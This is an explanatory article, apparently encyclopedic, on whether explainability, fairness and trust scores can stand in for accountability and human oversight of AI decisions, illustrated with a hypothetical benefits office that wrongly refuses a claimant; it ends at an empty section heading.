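# Explainability as a proxy for accountability: can explanation metrics replace human oversight of AI decisions?

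## What explainability, accountability and human oversight mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the degree to which a person can find out, in terms they understand, why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Accountability is a relation in which one person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it does. Developers can test and score a system for explainability, fairness and users' trust. Accountability and oversight are harder to score, so developers and regulators often take good test results as a sign that a system's decisions are accountable and under human control, an inference that is disputed largely because people define these terms differently.

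### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits office has 1,000 claims for housing support to decide. An AI system bought from an outside company recommends approving or refusing each claim, and an official reads the recommendation and signs the decision. She has one 40-hour working week for all the claims, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. Under the benefit rules, 900 of the recommendations are right and 100 are wrong, but nobody in the office knows which.

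In one of the wrong cases, a claimant called Dana declared an income of €1,100 a month, but her bank statements show monthly deposits of €1,600, so the system recommends refusal. The extra €500 is a loan from her brother, and the rules of this imaginary scheme do not count loans as income. The official signs anyway, and Dana receives a refusal letter.

As evidence that the refusal was accountable, the office could point to the signature, the reason the system printed beside its recommendation, or the company's test results, but Dana might reply that she has nobody to argue with.

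### Accountability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. The definition that writers on AI most often borrow comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used it to praise any official or agency that behaved openly, fairly and responsively, and in that broad sense nobody could establish whether a given agency was subject to accountability.

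Bovens therefore proposed a narrow sense of accountability, as a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If Dana appeals to a tribunal, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office must hand over the file, including the bank statements and the system's recommendation. The tribunal asks why the office counted a loan as income. It then finds the refusal unlawful and orders the office to pay Dana what she should have received. On Bovens's definition, a process that lacks any of these steps is not accountability.

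Scholars disagree about whether the last step is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, even if the forum can do nothing afterwards. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they occur, because this separates an account the actor owes from information the actor volunteers. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that ombudsmen count as forums, since in many countries they cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting wrongs put right. Consequences need not be punitive. Cranefield and Oren describe remedies that include correcting the error, compensating the person harmed and changing procedures to prevent a recurrence. For the benefits office, this last remedy might mean checking the batch for all other claimants whose deposits included a loan.

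An actor usually faces several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums such as parliaments, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and inspectors, professional associations, and social forums such as interest groups and clients. He doubts that the social ones are full forums, because they often lack any power to judge or sanction. By contrast, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies the relational definition to machine learning, argues that being harmed by a blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. On that view, Dana is owed an explanation in her own right, before any tribunal hears her case.

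Identifying the actor can be just as difficult. The official signed, but her manager allotted the 40 hours, the company trained the model and a ministry wrote the rules. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens writes that a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, all members collectively, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Courts often choose the organisation because they then don't have to trace who did what. Accountability is harder to establish when an outside supplier is involved. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers software that gives priority to its designer's own goals, and concludes that if the public can demand answers from the administration but not from the developer, answerability exists only in form.

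The actors who answer for an AI system are the people and organisations that built it, bought it and acted on it, and its output is part of their conduct. In the benefits office, the system itself cannot lose a job, pay arrears or be embarrassed before a committee. Kun (2025) asks in *Can AI be Accountable?* whether AI could itself be the actor, and observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or hold a discussion with it, let alone sanction it. Cranefield and Oren go further and sketch software agents that could demand accounts from one another and give them. By contrast, *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists treating AI systems as accountable persons among the obstacles to accountability, because the systems have no moral standing.

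Later writers on AI have mostly kept Bovens's structure and added to it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, requires five elements for an accountability relation: an actor, a forum, standards by which the forum judges, a process for calling on the actor to explain, and implications that follow. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds background conditions, including that the actor recognises the forum's authority and has limited power. Adding explicit standards is useful because a tribunal with no rule about loans could question the office but would have no basis for judging it.

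Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, which depends on what they knew and what they could have done. In an example Cranefield and Oren repeat from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, someone who leaves an empty seat between two strangers on a bus may be responsible for the strangers' later marriage, but nobody will call that person to account for it. Conversely, the official who had 2 minutes and 24 seconds for Dana's file may deserve little blame for the refusal, but the office still has to answer for it.

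Legal liability is exposure to legal consequences such as damages or punishment, and it can arise without any explanation. For example, a statute could require the office to pay a fixed sum for every wrongful refusal, without anyone asking how the refusal happened. The conditions for liability also depend on its kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Sources differ on whether liability is separate from accountability, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as a part of accountability.

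Transparency is the availability of information. If the office published the model's documentation on its website, no one in particular would be required to read it or entitled to demand a reply. Bovens argues that accountability requires openness, but that openness is not enough because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. Cranefield and Oren report that the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguishes degrees of transparency and accountability. An institution that only releases existing information is opaquely transparent. It has soft accountability if outsiders can demand explanations, and hard accountability if they can also impose sanctions or obtain compensation. A printed reason in Dana's letter would, at most, partly provide soft accountability.

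### Kinds of explanation

Many AI systems are opaque because they combine hundreds or millions of learned quantities in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Some researchers respond by building models that are simple enough to read directly. Others keep the opaque model and produce a post-hoc explanation with a separate method, for instance by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts the explanations most common in decision support into feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Dana's claim can illustrate each type, with invented numbers.

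A feature attribution assigns each input a share in the output. Say that the system gives every claim a risk score between 0 and 1, that the average score is 0.30 and that Dana's is 0.81. One common type of attribution divides the gap of 0.51 among the facts in her file:

| Fact in the file | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Deposits exceed declared income | +0.38 |
| Moved house in the past six months | +0.17 |
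| Earlier claim without problems | −0.04 |
| Total | +0.51 |

The official can see at a glance that the deposits mattered most. She cannot see from the table where the money came from.

A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the system would have recommended approval if deposits had been €1,250 a month instead of €1,600. Claimants may find this form of explanation the most practical because it resembles advice. For Dana the advice would be strange, because following it would mean refusing her brother's help.

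An explanation by similar cases shows earlier claims that resemble the current one and had the same outcome. The official might see three past claimants with unexplained deposits, all of whom the office refused. If some of them were also living on loans, the office was wrong to refuse them, and the comparison makes the same mistake look justified.

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation method. The office could have bought a points table instead, which gives three points if deposits exceed declared income by more than a quarter, two for a recent change of address and one for missing paperwork. The office would refuse anyone with five points or more. Dana would score five, three for her deposits and two for her change of address. Anyone with the table and her file could redo the sum, and a person who knows the benefit rules could see that the table has no line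 for loans.

Language models have added a fifth kind, written reasoning. A system that uses one might accompany its recommendation with a paragraph stating that the applicant's deposits are well above her declared income, which suggests undeclared earnings, and that refusal is therefore appropriate. The paragraph reads like a caseworker's note, but its fluency is not evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output. The recommendation may have depended on Dana's change of address, which does not appear in the paragraph. The same doubt applies to every kind of post-hoc explanation, but not to a points table that the office applies as written, because the table is both the model and the explanation.

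### Explaining the model, explaining the output, justifying the decision

People who ask for "an explanation" of Dana's refusal could be asking for any of three things.

They may want to know how the model works in general. Haag calls methods that answer this question global, meaning that they describe the logic behind all of a model's outputs. An auditor would need a global explanation to find out whether, across the 1,000 claims, the system marks down everyone who has recently moved house.

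They may want to know why the model produced this one output. Local methods, such as the attribution table and the counterfactual above, address that question. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) reports a proposal that people who deal with complex models need to understand only the basis for a single decision, not the entire model. That may suit the official, but it serves the auditor badly because a pattern of unfairness can be invisible in any single file.

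Or they may want to know why the decision was right, which is a request for justification. No description of the model, local or global, answers it. A justification appeals to a standard, such as the scheme's rules, the evidence in the file or the claimant's legal rights. Explanation and justification can each exist without the other. Suppose the attribution for Dana is perfectly faithful, so her deposits did drive the recommendation. The refusal is still wrong, because the rules exclude loans. Now suppose another claimant has savings far above the legal limit, and the official checks his bank statement herself before she refuses him. She can fully justify that refusal without knowing how the model reached the same conclusion.

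Under Bovens's definition, the actor must both explain and justify its own conduct. A tribunal would therefore want to hear why the office relied on the recommendation, why it allowed so little time for each file, and why nobody asked Dana about the money. A feature attribution would be at best one piece of the evidence it considered.

### Human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as an organisation deliberately assigning people to monitor an AI system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight aims to reduce risk, and the paper measures its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. According to the paper, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to change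 it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a similar definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". A lack of authority can also make oversight meaningless. According to the EDPS, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

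By these definitions, the signature on Dana's letter doesn't show whether the official oversaw the decision. If the official signs all 1,000 recommendations as they come, she has overseen none of them, even though she was present for every decision. Her oversight consists of whatever she does to find and change the 100 wrong ones. A colleague who never opens a file could also oversee the decisions, for example by noticing from the monthly figures that refusals have doubled among people who recently moved house.

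Some writers set a more demanding standard called meaningful human control. Under this standard, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

Oversight and accountability overlap but differ. Oversight, as the EDPS treats it, matters most while a decision can still be stopped. For Bovens, actors are accountable for their conduct after the fact, though they may behave better beforehand because they expect to have to account for it. The office could have one without the other. A conscientious official might correct most of the wrong recommendations in a country where no claimant can appeal. Or the office might dismiss the official and let the system send the letters, but still have to defend each refusal before a tribunal and pay when it loses. The EDPS also warns that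 adding a human to the process, here through the official's signature, should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

### Proxies and the substitution claim

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. A benefits office that wants to know whether it serves claimants well might measure how quickly its staff answer the telephone. Answering speed is easy to measure and related to good service, but it stops being informative if staff learn to pick up at once and hang up early.

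Explainability researchers openly use the term "proxy". *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, reports a call for "quantitative proxy metrics" that developers could use to assess the quality of explanations objectively and compare methods, alongside evaluation by people. Such a metric is a proxy for the quality of an explanation. When a company then offers it as evidence that a benefits office is accountable, it becomes a much less direct proxy, because the score may not track the quality of explanations and good explanations may not bring accountability.

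Explainability, fairness and trust are design values, meaning values that designers turn into requirements a system can pass or fail. The substitution claim is that good scores on design values can substitute for accountability and human oversight. It has a strong form and a weak form, and people who appear to disagree about it are sometimes defending different forms.

In the strong form of the claim, scores replace oversight. The company shows that its system passes a threshold for explanation quality, treats groups of claimants equally by some measure and earns high trust ratings from users. The office concludes that its decisions are accountable and under control, and it reduces the official's role to a signature or removes it. Few writers state this claim outright, but some come close. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that designers can "enable human oversight, and ensure accountability"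 by building explainability into AI. Taken literally, "ensure" means that explainability is sufficient for accountability. But the same passage also calls for robust mechanisms to determine responsibility and correct harm, so it probably isn't meant as the strong form.

In the weak form, scores are evidence for the people who oversee a system and for the forums that judge those overseers. The official uses the attribution table to decide how much time to spend on each file, and the auditor uses a fairness score to decide where to look. Gaube and colleagues take roughly this view, writing that explainability and risk metrics may be prerequisites for effective oversight. The EU's AI Act takes a similar view. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, lists tools for interpreting a system's output among the aids for human overseers, who must also be able to disregard or reverse that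 output.

The two forms need different arguments. *Human-controllable AI* calls explainability necessary for people to intervene in AI decisions. If that is true, it supports the weak form but not the strong one, because explainability could be necessary without being sufficient. A defender of the strong form has to show that nothing important is lost when the office relies on the score instead of the official. They could argue that a well-tested system would wrongly refuse fewer people than an official who has 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file, and that claimants care more about this than about who signs the decision.

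Evidence could count against either form. If systems with high scores kept producing wrong refusals that nobody caught or had to answer for, that would undermine the strong form. The weak form is only that a score gives useful information to a person who can act on it. It could still be false if, for example, a convincing explanation made the official more willing to sign the 100 wrong recommendations along with the 900 right ones.

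## The case that measured design values can stand in for accountability

Few people have argued for the strong form of the substitution claim in full. Its parts appear in separate work on ethics, engineering design and software metrics, and together they form the following argument.

1. Developers cannot write accountability into a specification, because it is a relation between people and no test of the software can confirm that it exists.
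2. They can break accountability down into values such as explainability and fairness, then into norms, and finally into requirements that they can test.
3. Each requirement has a measure.
4. The measures track what a forum would ask about the system's decisions.
5. A system that passes the tests is therefore accountable in practice.

The benefits office can require in its contract that the system return a recommendation within two seconds, and check this with a stopwatch. Requiring the system to be accountable achieves little, because whether anyone answers for Dana's refusal depends on the office's managers, the appeal rules and the tribunal. Similarly, the company's engineers answer to their employer, the market, their scientific peers and the state, but usually no single forum reviews the values in what they design. Design methods that make engineers consult the people affected and record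 the reasons for their choices can serve as a proxy for such a forum.

### Breaking a value down into requirements

The usual tool for translating values into design requirements is a value hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy as an example. In a particular setting, the people affected might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erase their data. Designers could then turn informed consent into a requirement that users opt in before the system processes any data, and confidentiality into a requirement for encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

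A hierarchy for accountability in the benefits office might contain these rows:

| Value | Norm | Requirement the company can test |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Officials can find out which facts drove a recommendation | Replacing the facts that the explanation ranks highest changes the risk score most |
| Fairness | Older and younger claimants run the same risk of a wrong decision | Error rates for the two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points |
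| Trust | Officials are willing to rely on the system | Officials give it an average of at least 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire |

The lower rows of the table do not follow logically from the higher ones. Aizenberg and van den Hoven write that the same norms may be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting, and that people may reject a proposed breakdown. They consider the hierarchy useful because it gives such disagreements a structure. A tenants' association could object that no row covers how long Dana has to send in evidence, and the office would have to add one or explain why not.

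Each element exists "for the sake of" the one above it, which can mean four things. The lower element may be a means to the higher one or a goal whose achievement contributes to it. It may also enable the higher one without contributing directly, or only remove an obstacle. If faithful explanations are a means to accountability, enough such means might add up to it, as the strong form of the substitution claim requires. The weak form requires only that explanations enable accountability. They would then help a tribunal question the office, but an office with perfect explanations and no tribunal would still not be accountable.

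Proponents of the approach behind value hierarchies don't assume that a system should replace the person. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask designers to consider what an activity achieves besides its immediate goal. A university could automate advice on course choices and match each student's grades and specialisation well, but students might still lose the conversation in which a counsellor draws out an unexpected interest or calms their anxiety. Likewise, an official who phones Dana to ask about her deposits would learn about the loan, but a hierarchy that covers only the recommendation leaves out the phone call.

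### Who defends which part

The link between explaining a system and answering for it has a well-known source in AI ethics. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared published sets of principles for AI. They found four that bioethics already uses (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and argued for a fifth, explicability. They define explicability as a combination of intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). Because one term covers both, an organisation can easily report a good explanation as progress on both. But the definition keeps the two questions separate, and the attribution table in Dana's file covers only how the system works.

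Delft Design for Values (2018), which promotes the design approach behind value hierarchies, defines accountability as "being able to explain and justify decisions". This definition includes no forum and no consequences, which makes it easier to treat accountability as a capability that engineers build, although justifying a decision still requires more than a feature attribution.

The published work closest to the whole argument is probably *Trustworthy AI*, a review for developers by Li, Qi and colleagues (2021). They describe ways to evaluate robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness and privacy, then define accountability as the "comprehensive justification" of all these requirements. They conclude that the evaluation of accountability is reflected in how far people can evaluate the requirements and their impact. On this view, the benefits office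 would need no separate test for accountability once it had tested everything else.

Even so, Li and colleagues do not support the strong form of this case. They say the people responsible for a system must be obliged to justify its design and operation, and they expect auditors to review that justification. They also warn that improving each property separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system, because the properties interact. For example, the office could explain why it refused Dana's claim by showing her three similar claims, but this would reduce the privacy of the three other claimants.

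Other researchers measure accountability itself by assessing the organisation rather than the model. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, start with a definition of accountability close to Bovens's. They reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, including government and company frameworks, and extracted eleven "process metrics". Most are yes-or-no questions about whether an organisation has a particular procedure.

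| Part of accountability | Process metrics | What the benefits office could show |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities; governance committee; risk tolerance; staff training; assessment of staff capability | A contract that names who answers for errors; training certificates |
| Auditability | Records of data; records of models; system records and logs; auditing | The version of the system that assessed Dana's claim, and an auditor's report |
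| Redressability | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | A form for reporting wrong refusals; a backup if the system fails |

The catalogue pairs these procedures with the resources they need, such as laws and documentation tools, and with the documents they produce. Xia and colleagues call the yes-or-no format a first step towards something more sophisticated. They also note that earlier catalogues from the US standards agency NIST and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, focus on properties of models and contain no metrics for accountability.

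These metrics support the substitution claim better than explainability scores do because they describe people and procedures that a forum would ask about. However, five of the eleven concern who is responsible, four concern records and audits, and only two concern putting things right. The office could answer yes to all eleven while Dana waits for her money, because it can have a form for reporting wrong refusals without paying the people who fill it in.

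The strong form is easier to find in compliance practice than in academic argument. Xia and colleagues describe AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework that uses process checks and technical tests to assess systems against a list of principles, including accountability. Credo AI, a commercial platform, builds similar checks into its software for managing AI policies. A busy purchaser may treat a pass on either product as equivalent to accountability, even if its makers don't claim that. Critics think researchers have encouraged this habit. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, a position paper, argues that the AI community has accepted mathematical definitions of privacy, fairness and transparency as "pillars of accountability", and that these definitions give a false impression that the values are sufficiently present in the technology. This is an opponent's description,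 and it doesn't establish how often an office removes a reviewer because a system scored well.

Some researchers who want better measures say that turning values into tests is unfinished work. In June 2026, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, called for methods that make stakeholders' values explicit, comparable and measurable. They found that existing value-based design methods are good at discovering what people care about but leave most of it in qualitative form. They also give an example of how a system can meet a requirement but fail to serve the value behind it. A simplified interface meant to make a system accessible can remove information that some users with particular needs depend on. They propose combining statistical measures with interviews and surveys of the people affected, which puts them nearer the weak form.

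### Scoring explanations

Researchers score explanations either by calculation alone or by studying the people who use them. *Explainable AI (XAI)* calls the first kind of metric objective and the second human-centred. The benefits office example illustrates both, again with invented numbers.

A deletion test is one way to calculate faithfulness. Starting with the fact the explanation ranks highest, the tester replaces each fact in turn with a typical value, runs the system again after each replacement, and records how quickly the output falls. The attribution table for Dana ranked her deposits highest (+0.38), then her recent move (+0.17), then her earlier claim (−0.04). Suppose for simplicity that the system adds these contributions to the average score of 0.30. Replacing the deposits lowers her risk score from 0.81 to 0.43. Replacing the move as well lowers it to 0.26, and then replacing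 the earlier claim raises it to 0.30. The mean of the three new scores is 0.33.

Ranking the same facts in the opposite order would produce scores of 0.85, 0.68 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.61. A lower mean is better because it indicates that the explanation put the facts that most raised the score at the top. In practice, the company would repeat the test on many claims and report the average.

A tester can also use deletion to check written reasoning. A language model's paragraph about Dana mentioned only her deposits and income. If the tester changes only her address history and the risk score drops by 0.17, the paragraph left out something that affected the output.

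Sometimes the explanation is a small model that imitates the large one. Li and colleagues describe fidelity as the precision of that imitation. If a short list of rules gives the same recommendation as the system in 940 of the 1,000 claims, its fidelity is 94 per cent. In the other 60, the rules would explain a recommendation that the system did not make. Some researchers have used cruder substitutes, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of rules, assuming that people understand smaller models more easily.

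Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. The tester might raise Dana's declared income from €1,100 to €1,105, confirm that the risk score is still 0.81, and compare the new attributions with the old:

| Fact in the file | Original | Stable method | Unstable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits exceed declared income | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
| Moved house in the past six months | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
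| Earlier claim without problems | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

One simple score adds up the changes in the attributions, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total size of the original attributions, which is 0.59. The changes total 0.04 for the stable method, a score of about 7 per cent, and 0.46 for the unstable one, a score of about 78 per cent. An official using the unstable method would see the deposits ranked as most important in one file and the move ranked as most important in a nearly identical one.

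Other tests need people. To find out whether users can predict the system's recommendations, a tester shows one group of officials past recommendations with explanations and another group the same recommendations without them. Both groups then guess what the system will recommend for 50 new claims. The tester chooses 25 approvals and 25 refusals, so that nobody can do well by always guessing "approve". If the officials who saw explanations average 41 correct guesses and the others average 33, the explanations have raised accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent. Officials earn a point for predicting what the system will do even when the system is wrong, as it was when it refused Dana's claim.

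Li and colleagues also list a measure of how well the person and the system perform together. Suppose the official overrides 20 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations but also reverses 5 of the 900 right ones. The office then makes 915 right decisions instead of 900. A score for joint performance comes closer to measuring oversight than any score for the explanation alone, although the official in this example still lets 80 errors through.

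Satisfaction scales are simpler. The tester asks officials to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree with statements such as "the explanation is detailed enough" or "the explanation helps me do my work". An official who answers 4, 5, 3 and 4 gives the explanation an average score of 4.0.

None of these scores has become standard. In 2021, Li and colleagues wrote that measuring explainability directly and quantitatively was still an unsolved problem, and they called for a unified metric. The same year, *Explainable AI (XAI)* attributed the difficulty partly to the lack of a ground truth, since most models have no known correct explanation to compare others with. A company can therefore choose the score on which its product does best, unless the buyer names one in advance.

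### Scoring fairness

Fairness scores have more precise definitions than explainability scores, but they can conflict with each other. Li and colleagues place the definitions that compare groups of people under three principles. Independence requires the system to make a given decision at the same rate for each group. Separation requires equal rates across groups among people who are alike in the relevant fact, such as being entitled to a benefit. Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same recommendation, the same share of each group is entitled to the benefit.

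Equalised odds is a common version of separation. It requires that entitled people in each group run the same risk of refusal, and that people who are not entitled have the same chance of a mistaken approval. Suppose that 500 of the office's claimants are aged 40 or over, of whom 400 are entitled to support, and 500 are under 40, of whom 300 are entitled. The system's 100 errors might fall as follows:

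| | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled but refused | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Not entitled but approved | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All refusals | 130 of 500 (26%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Entitled people among those refused | 40 of 130 (31%) | 30 of 210 (14%) |

The system satisfies equalised odds exactly, because both error rates are 10 per cent in both groups. It fails independence, because it refuses younger claimants much more often, and it fails sufficiency, because a refusal is more likely to be wrong if the claimant is older. The company could not fix all of this by adjusting the system. Li and colleagues point out that independence and separation cannot both hold when group membership is correlated with the true answer, and here age is correlated with entitlement.

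Real data rarely satisfy any of these principles exactly, so developers usually report the size of the gap between groups. The requirement in the office's value hierarchy allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in error rates, and the system's gap is zero. If the office also cares about gender, it can test age and gender separately or compare every combination, such as younger women with older men. Testing every combination tends to meet a stronger ethical standard, but it needs more data.

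To calculate equalised odds, the company must know who was entitled. Nobody in the benefits office knows which 100 of this week's recommendations are wrong, so the company would have to use past claims that officials investigated thoroughly. If those officials counted loans as income, the test data would record people like Dana as not entitled, and refusing their claims would count as correct.

### Scoring trust

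Trust questionnaires resemble satisfaction scales, but their statements are about the system rather than the explanation. An official might rate three statements from 1 to 7, giving 6 to "I can rely on the system", 5 to "the system is dependable" and 2 to "I am suspicious of the system's recommendations". The last statement expresses distrust, so the tester subtracts her rating from 8 and gets 6. Her average is 5.7, above the office's pass mark of 5.

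*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) cites a review of 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. Of these, 28 included trust, and 12 treated transparency as a key way to foster it. If people trust AI systems for being explainable, fair and accountable, a high trust rating might seem to confirm all three.

The result depends on whom the tester asks. Knowles and colleagues distinguish users, who work with a system, from subjects, about whom it makes decisions, and controllers, who build, buy, assess or regulate it. In the benefits office, the official is a user, Dana is a subject, and the company is a controller. Most of the literature the paper analyses concerns users, and a questionnaire for officials would leave out Dana's opinion. The paper also reports that the formal criteria controllers apply may not match those of users and subjects. For instance,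 ordinary ideas of fairness do not always agree with statistical ones.

People may also trust the organisation behind a system, or the laws and sanctions that constrain it. Knowles and colleagues report research in which people behaved more trustworthily when they expected to be held to account. Officials might therefore trust the system partly because they know that a tribunal will correct its mistakes. In that case, an office that used their high ratings as a reason to weaken appeals would remove one cause of those ratings.

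### Standards for explainability and transparency

Technical standards could help the argument by specifying which tests count and what passing them means. The most recent standard on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, does less than that. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published its first edition in September 2025. It covers the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems, and is meant for researchers, companies, policymakers and end users, among others. ISO describes it as guidance on which methods suit different stakeholders' objectives during a system's life. The office could use it to choose different explanations for its officials, its auditors and Dana, but choosing a method doesn't establish whether the resulting explanation is good enough.

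IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, is closer to a test. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for different groups such as users and accident investigators. A buyer can ask for a particular level and check whether the system reaches it. But even at a high level, an investigator who receives full records needs the authority to question the people who ran the system.

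### Why use a proxy at all

Defenders of scores can reply to many objections by pointing out that every audit uses proxies. A financial auditor checks a sample of invoices instead of every payment. A restaurant inspector measures the refrigerator's temperature because she cannot track which diners fall ill. Both rely on quantities that matter mainly because they are related to something else, and nobody thinks restaurants would be safer if inspectors stopped taking temperatures.

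Scores also make systems easier to compare. If two companies each offer the benefits office a system, the office can run both on the same past claims and compare the gaps in error rates. It would learn much less from the companies' assurances that accountability is a core value. Once the office has a set of checked claims, it can also easily rerun the calculated tests whenever the company updates the system, whereas a tribunal hearing takes time and usually concerns one person.

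Perhaps the greatest advantage of scores is that the office can obtain them before anyone suffers harm, whereas a forum often acts only after someone complains. Suppose a different system wrongly refused 5 per cent of entitled older claimants and 20 per cent of entitled younger ones. A fairness test could reveal the 15-point gap before the office bought the system. A tribunal that heard appeals one at a time might take years to notice it, and would learn nothing from claimants who never appealed.

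A defender also shouldn't have to compare scores with an ideal human overseer. Herrmann and colleagues argue that users typically lack the information, authority and context to oversee algorithmic decisions meaningfully. When a system also determines which options people see, their involvement may provide only the appearance of control. The official who signed Dana's refusal is in roughly this position, so replacing the official's signature with a rigorous test might protect more claimants.

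These are good reasons to use scores, but most of them support the weak form equally well, because the office can test a system before buying it and still keep its official and its appeals. To replace them, the office would need to show that the scores cover whatever a forum would have asked. Dana's case is a problem for that claim even if every score measures exactly what its name suggests. In the examples above, Dana is wrongly refused even though the explanation of her refusal passes the deletion test and is stable, officials can predict the system, its error rates are equal across age groups, and the official trusts it.

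A defender can answer that the hierarchy was missing a requirement. On this view, the company should add test claims in which deposits include loans from relatives, and fail any system that recommends refusing those claims. This is a fair answer, since designers expect to revise value hierarchies, and the new test might protect every later claimant in Dana's position. But someone has to discover the mistake before the company can write the test, most likely Dana, an official who phones her, or a tribunal that hears her appeal.

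## Whether accountability needs explanations at all

A tribunal could decide Dana's appeal from her bank statements and the benefit rules, and see that the refusal was wrong without knowing how the system arrived at a risk score of 0.81. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Some think an organisation can use a system that tests have shown to be reliable, and answer for the results, without explaining its outputs. Others think Dana cannot hold anyone to account unless she can find out why the office refused her, because otherwise she would not know what to dispute.

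### Reliability as a sufficient standard

The case for reliability is clearest in medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that AI should not have to meet a higher standard. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes his conclusion that putting explainability before diagnostic accuracy is unwarranted in fields where people do not understand the underlying causes. A less accurate system misses more diseases and sends more patients for unnecessary tests, and doctors have a duty to prevent those harms.

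The benefits office might face the same choice. Suppose that in 1,000 claims a week, a system that staff can read makes 150 mistakes and an opaque one makes 100. Choosing the readable system would give 50 more people the wrong decision each week, and few of them would think an explanation was worth it. But the office may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear inverse relation between the two, so the office would have to test both systems to find out.

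Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) based their version of this position on a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing an AI system's result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could then give the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommended without knowing how the system chose it. Durán counts formal methods, expert competence and research culture as evidence of reliability, as well as test scores. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on test data but would still fail this standard, because experts do not consider the shape of a face a sign of criminality. To apply the standard, experts therefore need to know at least which inputs a system uses.

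Buijsman connects the moral side of the argument to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. The usual example is a criminal trial, whose procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A court that follows the procedure is justified in its verdict even if the verdict is wrong. By this reasoning, the office was justified in refusing Dana if its system is right often enough and it treated her claim like the other 999. But the comparison also supports the case for explanations, because trials reach good verdicts partly by letting the accused see the evidence and answer it.

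Maya Krishnan (2020) considers several reasons for wanting explanations and finds none of them decisive. She argues that decision-makers do not need explanations to justify relying on a system, because its reliability already does so. She also argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify discrimination, and that developers can correct for bias without knowing how the model works. The benefits office could calculate its error rates for older and younger claimants without any explanations.

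Krishnan also suggested that, to combine their own judgment with an AI system's output, people need only know which features the system uses. Buijsman doubts this, because lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. The official might know that the system uses bank deposits and still not realise that it counts loans as income.

### The "bait and switch"

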